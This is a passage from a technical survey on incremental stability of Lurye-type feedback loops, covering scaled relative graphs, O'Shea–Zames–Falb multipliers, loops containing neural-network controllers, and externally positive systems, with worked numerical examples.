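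A different norm or a cleverer proof would not help, because trajectories of this network can really separate. Choose an input that keeps only neuron 2 on for one unit of time, then only neuron 1 for the next, and so on, with quick changes in between. Over each pair of phases, the difference from a neighbouring trajectory is multiplied by the matrix

e⁻² × [rows (1, 4) and (−4, −15)],

which has an eigenvalue of about −1.89. Small differences therefore nearly double every two units of time, even though the network returns to zero from any state once the input is gone.

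Contraction of a system's parts can still be used to prove the whole system stable when the whole does not contract. Gokhale and colleagues combine a machine's controller with an observer, which estimates the machine's state from measurements. They assume that the machine would contract if the controller knew its state exactly, and that the observer contracts for any input and measurements. Under mild Lipschitz conditions, the combined loop then has a globally stable equilibrium. The proof applies the observer's incremental property to the true state and its estimate, which both solve the observer's equation. Their difference therefore vanishes exponentially and acts on the contracting machine as a fading disturbance.

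### Sectors and slopes as discs

Scaled graphs show the two kinds of constraint as regions of the complex plane. Each input signal u and its output y give a point whose distance from the origin is ‖y‖/‖u‖ and whose angle is the angle between u and y, treated as vectors. These points form the system's scaled graph. The scaled relative graph replaces u and y with Δu and Δy, the differences between two inputs and between their outputs. The largest distance from the origin is the gain for the scaled graph and the incremental gain for the scaled relative graph.

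A function in the sector [a, b] has a scaled graph inside the disc whose diameter is the interval [a, b] on the real axis. A function with slopes in [α, β] has a scaled relative graph inside the disc with diameter [α, β].

Krebbekx, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude-Dependent Bode Diagrams via Scaled Relative Graphs*, work with a loop that resembles a phase-locked loop, a circuit that synchronises one oscillation with another:

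ẏ = −2y − sin y + u.

The linear part turns y into ẏ + 2y, which multiplies a sine wave of frequency ω by 2 + jω. Its points lie on the vertical line through 2. The loop is stable if this line does not touch the mirror image of the disc for sin y, and if their distance is r, the gain is at most 1/r. With a lower limit a for the sector and α for the slopes, the distances are 2 + a and 2 + α. Both limits depend on how large y can become:

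| Largest size of y | Sector of sin | Slope interval of sin | Gain bound | Incremental gain bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| π/2 | [0.637, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.379 | 0.5 |
| π | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 1 |
| no limit | [−0.217, 1] | [−1, 1] | 0.561 | 1 |

The bounds in the last row are exact. When a constant input holds y at about 4.49, y is 0.561 times the input. Near y = π, a small change in a constant input changes y by the same amount as the input. Using the sector disc to bound differences would therefore understate the incremental gain by almost half.

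Chen and colleagues prove that separated scaled relative graphs imply a finite incremental gain under weaker assumptions than earlier work. Their result also covers components that are unbounded on their own, such as an integrator, if one compares signals up to every finite time instead of over all time.

Krebbekx and colleagues need both discs, because the table is only useful if one knows how large y becomes. The sector disc bounds ‖y‖ in terms of ‖u‖. The slope disc bounds ‖ẏ‖ in terms of the size of the input's rate of change, since the rate of change of sin y is cos y times ẏ. For a signal that starts at zero, the two together limit the peak:

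max |y| ≤ √(2‖y‖‖ẏ‖).

A smaller peak gives smaller discs and tighter gains, so the aim is to find the smallest peak consistent with the calculation's own bounds. The slope restriction here relates successive points on the same trajectory.

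## Constraints that link different times

A feedback loop applies the same activation φ at every time step, so the input-output pairs of φ at two different steps lie on the same graph, like those of two neurons in one network. A proof can therefore use coupling constraints between the two steps. A multiplier that contains such couplings is called a dynamic multiplier. Dynamic multipliers prove stability for many loops where constant multipliers fail, but in general they do not bound the distance between two trajectories.

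### The O'Shea–Zames–Falb class

Let vₜ and wₜ = φ(vₜ) be the activation's input and output at step t, and let sₜ = vₜ − wₜ. Suppose that φ has slopes in [0, 1] and that φ(0) = 0. As v increases, neither w nor v − w ever decreases, so sorting the steps by w also sorts them by s. By the rearrangement inequality, the sum of the products of two lists is largest when both lists are in the same order. Pairing each output with the value of s from k steps earlier therefore cannot raise the sum:

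Σₜ wₜsₜ ≥ Σₜ wₜsₜ₋ₖ for every whole number k.

The sums cover all steps of a signal that starts from zero and has finite size. A negative k links a step to a later one. Turner derives the continuous-time version from the integral of φ, which is convex because φ never decreases.

Now choose weights hₖ ≥ 0 for k ≠ 0 that add up to at most 1. Weighting the inequalities and adding them gives

Σₜ wₜ(sₜ − Σₖ hₖsₜ₋ₖ) ≥ 0.

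These constraints form the discrete-time O'Shea–Zames–Falb class. If every hₖ is zero, only the sum over time of the sector constraints w(v − w) ≥ 0 remains. If the activation is odd, meaning φ(−v) = −φ(v), the weights may also be negative as long as their absolute values add up to at most 1. In continuous time, a non-negative function of the delay replaces the list of weights, possibly with extra weights on single delays. Turner credits O'Shea with the idea and Zames and Falb with later making the mathematics precise.

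### How delays extend a stability proof

As before, W(ω) is the linear part's response from w to v at frequency ω, here in radians per step. For slopes in [0, 1], the circle criterion requires 1 − W(ω) to have a positive real part at every frequency. Delaying a sine wave by k steps multiplies it by e^(−jωk), so the weights combine into

M(ω) = 1 − Σₖ hₖe^(−jωk).

If the linear part is stable, the loop has a finite gain whenever

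Re[M(ω)(1 − W(ω))] > 0 for every ω.

This is because v = Ww when there is no external input, so s = −(1 − W)w at each frequency. The condition would then make the sum in the constraint negative for every nonzero trajectory, which is impossible. With M = 1, the condition is the circle criterion. A complex M rotates 1 − W in the complex plane, so a loop can satisfy the condition even at frequencies where the real part of 1 − W is negative.

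Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025), in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, study the loop

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ − 2gwₜ, vₜ = xₜ + 0.46xₜ₋₁ + dₜ,

where g sets the strength of the feedback. The circle criterion holds up to g ≈ 0.65. At g = 0.7 it fails for a wave that repeats every four steps, where 1 − W ≈ −0.075 − 0.862j. The multiplier with the single weight h₁ = 0.91 equals 1 + 0.91j there, and the product has real part 0.71. The product also has a positive real part at every other frequency, so the loop has a finite gain. The table gives upper bounds on the gain from d to w.

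| g | Circle criterion | Gain bound, any φ with slopes in [0, 1] | Gain bound, odd φ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | holds | 3.76 | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | fails | 5.73 | 4.69 |
| 0.8 | fails | 10.96 | 7.07 |
| 0.9 | fails | 121.28 | 12.42 |
| 1.0 | fails | none | 31.74 |

The last row is different because a multiplier can rotate 1 − W by only a limited angle. For a wave that repeats every three steps, a multiplier with non-negative weights rotates 1 − W by at most 30°, and g = 1 requires at least 42°. Negative weights allow a larger rotation, but only for odd activations.

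Researchers have conjectured that a loop without a suitable O'Shea-Zames-Falb multiplier is not robustly stable over all the activations in question. In *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers*, Su, Seiler and colleagues (2021) split a possible proof into three steps and identified the obstacles in each.

### Loops that contain neural networks

In *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021) used the class to estimate regions of attraction. One of their tests used a vehicle-steering controller from Yin and colleagues with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The estimated region is an ellipsoid xᵀXx ≤ 1, which is generally larger when the trace of X (the sum of its diagonal entries) is smaller.

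| Multiplier | Trace of X | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.842 | 98 | 0.9 s |
| With links to the previous step | 2.726 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| With links to the previous and next steps | 2.696 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

Most of the improvement comes from linking each neuron to its own previous value, which Yin and colleagues had already done. Adding links to the next step lowers the trace by only about 1% and takes 17 times as long.

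Measuring from a nonzero equilibrium generally shifts each neuron's activation function differently, so constraints that link different neurons are no longer valid. But each shifted function stays the same over time, so constraints that link a neuron to its own past remain valid.

Constraints can link different neurons when the network has no biases and the equilibrium is zero. In a second test, such a network with ten tanh neurons balanced a linearised pendulum. Linking each neuron only to its own past hardly enlarged the estimated region, but also linking different neurons enlarged it considerably.

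### Subtracting a second trajectory

Kulkarni and Safonov showed in 2002 that dynamic multipliers do not in general preserve incremental positivity, as Heath and colleagues report. A constraint defined by such a multiplier can therefore hold along every trajectory but fail for the difference between two trajectories. Miller (2025) warns in *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems* that using these multipliers in incremental proofs may thus produce invalid certificates.

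Two input sequences to a ReLU that are zero except at steps 0 and 1 are enough to show the failure. With h₁ = 1, the sum in the constraint is w₀s₀ + w₁(s₁ − s₀).

| | v₀ | w₀ | s₀ | v₁ | w₁ | s₁ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second sequence | −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The inputs differ by 1 at both steps, but the outputs differ only at step 1, where the ReLU is on.

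The cause is the same as in LipSDP's invalid coupling, with times in place of neurons. The shifted function that turns Δvₜ into Δwₜ depends on v′ₜ, the input along the second trajectory, so it changes from step to step as v′ₜ does. A link between two times is valid only if the same function acts at both. Which links survive depends on the second trajectory:

| Second trajectory | Shifted function | Links that survive |
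|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same at every step | all delays, with non-negative weights |
| Periodic with period T | repeats after T steps | delays of T, 2T, 3T and so on |
| Arbitrary | can differ at every step | none in general |

Negative weights cannot be used even in the constant case, because an odd function is usually no longer odd after a shift. Saturation, for example, returns v for v between −1 and 1 and is constant outside this range. Starting from v′ = 1, its output falls when the input falls but does not rise when the input rises.

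A constant diagonal multiplier, such as the one behind the circle criterion, contains no links, so it survives subtraction of any trajectory.

### Constant inputs and noise

Heath and colleagues call a loop offset stable if every input that settles to a constant produces an output that settles to a constant determined only by the input's final value. Here, a signal settles to a constant if its deviation from that constant has finite size. They proved that a suitable multiplier with non-negative weights guarantees offset stability. The multiplier's gain bound also applies to deviations from each steady state, because φ shifted to that state has the same slope interval and does not change over time.

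A finite gain alone does not guarantee offset stability. The earlier loop x⁺ = 0.9 x sin x + d has a finite gain, but at d = 0.2 it can come to rest at either of two values.

Multipliers that rely on oddness do not guarantee it either. In *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals*, Heath and Carrasco (2024) tested the two-step loop above with saturation as φ. They switched on a constant input of 2.7 at step 1 in one run and at step 2 in another. At g = 0.6 and g = 0.8, the difference between the outputs faded. At g = 1, where a finite gain can be proved only with an odd multiplier, the outputs kept oscillating.

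One can work out by hand that w repeats the values 1, 1 and about −0.97 in the oscillation. The same input also allows a steady output of about 0.39, which attracts nearby trajectories. The two inputs differ at only one step, but the outputs remain out of phase forever.

Noise that continues indefinitely has an infinite sum of squares, so Heath and colleagues measure it by its root mean square (RMS) over a long time. They show that a loop with gain h turns an input of RMS ε into an output of RMS at most hε. To prove this, they cut the input off at time T. The output up to T cannot depend on later inputs, so the sum of its squares up to T is at most h² times the input's sum over the same period. Dividing by T and letting T grow gives the RMS bound. If the loop is offset stable, the same bound holds for noise added to a constant input, with the output measured from its steady value.

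### Periodic inputs

Periodic inputs can cause more trouble. In 2004 Fromion and Safonov presented a continuous-time loop whose linear part has the response

W(ω) = −g/((1 − ω² + 0.1jω)(100 + jω)), with g = 909.

Heath and colleagues print the first factor with two terms swapped, but the form given here reproduces their numerical limits. A dynamic multiplier proves that the loop has a finite gain for every φ with slopes in [0, 1], but the input sin 2t can still produce either of two periodic responses, depending on the initial state. Both responses attract nearby trajectories. When φ is a saturation, one response has amplitude 0.49 at the activation's input and never reaches the saturation limits, while the other does.

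Heath and colleagues then replaced the saturation with a dead zone, which returns zero for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and has slope 1 outside that range. In simulations, they found one response with the same period as the input and two with three times that period.

The two-step loop was even less regular. φ was a dead zone between −0.2 and 0.2, and the input repeated the values 1, 0.6, −0.6, −1 and 0. At g = 0.7, the output settled into a five-step cycle. At g = 0.9, where the loop is still offset stable, a million-step simulation showed no exact cycle. The output almost repeated every 40 steps, but small deviations persisted.

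The estimated Lyapunov exponent was 0.012, so nearby trajectories separate by about 1.2% per step on average. A positive exponent indicates chaos, although a simulation cannot prove it. The irregular part of the output had an RMS of 0.0005, compared with 0.41 for the repeating part.

Altshuller's multipliers can rule out such behaviour for an input of a given period T. They use only delays that are whole multiples of T, because the constraints linking times that far apart still hold after a periodic trajectory is subtracted. If a suitable multiplier exists and the loop has a response of period T, that response is unique and every other trajectory converges to it. Heath and colleagues also proved that any O'Shea–Zames–Falb multiplier with other delays fails for some non-decreasing function that varies in time with period T.

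The theorem requires that a periodic response exists. Altshuller called its existence well known, but Heath and colleagues found no evidence for this claim. They proved that a periodic response exists for slope-restricted activations when the linear part has finitely many states, the input has no jumps or arbitrarily steep changes, and a suitable O'Shea–Zames–Falb multiplier exists.

Altshuller's multipliers stop working at much weaker feedback than the full class does. In Fromion and Safonov's loop, none exists for inputs of period π once g exceeds 73.37, while the full class can still be used to prove a finite gain at g = 909. At g = 50, Heath and colleagues found suitable multipliers for periods from π to 1.08π, but none exists for a period of 0.99π. In the two-step loop at g = 0.7, suitable multipliers exist for periods of three and five steps, but not for any even period or any odd period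 longer than five.

Altshuller multipliers can cover all periods only if the circle criterion also holds. At the frequency ω = π/T, a delay of one period multiplies a wave by −1 and a delay of two periods multiplies it by 1. M(ω) is therefore real and positive and cannot change the phase of 1 − W, so the real part of 1 − W must be positive at that frequency. As T takes all positive values, π/T covers all positive frequencies, and the requirement becomes the circle criterion. For Fromion and Safonov's loop, this criterion holds only up to g = 20.77.

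### Whether stability should include continuity

Zames's 1966 definition of stability requires the output to depend continuously on the input, so that small changes such as noise cannot have drastic effects. Kulkarni and Safonov pointed out the irony that the definition Zames and Falb published two years later does not require continuity.

Heath and colleagues agree that a loop without a finite incremental gain can behave badly, but deny that low sensitivity to noise requires one. Their RMS bounds support this for noise added to a signal that fades or settles to a constant. The bounds may be too loose to be useful, however. At g = 0.9 in the two-step loop, the bound of 121.28 allows noise of RMS 0.01 to move the output by an RMS of 1.2. Because RMS is a long-run average here, bounding it also permits large deviations if they are rare enough.

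The bounds leave the question open for inputs that keep changing. In Fromion and Safonov's loop, a temporary disturbance could move the system from one periodic response to the other, where it would stay after the disturbance ended. Heath and colleagues accept that the lack of continuity may matter for periodic inputs. Offset stability may therefore be enough for a controller that holds a machine at a fixed setting, but for the ship in waves discussed earlier, it would not guarantee that the long-run motion is independent of the starting state.

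### Positive systems

A simple test for incremental stability is exact for some linear parts. *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems* (Drummond, Guiver and Turner, 2025) considers linear parts that are externally positive, meaning that a non-negative input always produces a non-negative output if the system starts from rest. Such a system amplifies constant signals at least as much as any sine wave, so W(0) is the largest value of |W(ω)|.

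Suppose that φ has slopes in [−δ, δ] and that the response from the external input d to v is also externally positive, with value E at frequency zero. If δW(0) < 1, then for trajectories from the same initial state

‖Δv‖ ≤ E‖Δd‖/(1 − δW(0)).

The proof uses |Δw| ≤ δ|Δv| at each time separately, without constraints that link different times. The test cannot be improved for this slope interval, because the loop with the linear function φ(v) = δv loses stability when δW(0) reaches 1.

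This result confirms a special case of the Kalman conjecture, which is that if a loop is stable for every linear function with a slope in an interval, it is stable for every φ with slopes in that interval. The conjecture is false in general, and so is Aizerman's conjecture, the corresponding statement for sectors. Piengeon and Guiver show in *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability* that an incremental version of Aizerman's conjecture holds for a class of positive Lurye systems.

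With a single activation, the test of Drummond and colleagues is the same as the classical small-gain condition, as they acknowledge. With several activations, it can be less restrictive than a small-gain test based on matrix norms. They compared the largest slope limit δ that each method could certify in two systems with two activations each:

| States | New test | Circle criterion | Norm-based test |
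|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 (0.006 s) | 1.40 (4.3 s) | 1.21 (0.9 s) |
| 34 | 1.87 (0.006 s) | 1.87 (2,567 s) | 1.44 (492 s) |

The new test is fast because it only needs the eigenvalues of a matrix whose size depends on the number of signals entering the activations. The circle criterion requires solving a semidefinite program that grows with the number of states.

The symmetric slope interval can make the new test much stricter than necessary for activations that never decrease. Apart from its sign, the linear part of the two-step loop is externally positive, and |W(0)| = 5.84g. For slopes in [−1, 1], the discrete-time version of the test therefore proves incremental stability only up to g ≈ 0.17. The circle criterion for slopes in [0, 1] proves it up to 0.65, because that interval excludes φ(v) = −v, which would turn the loop's negative feedback into positive feedback.
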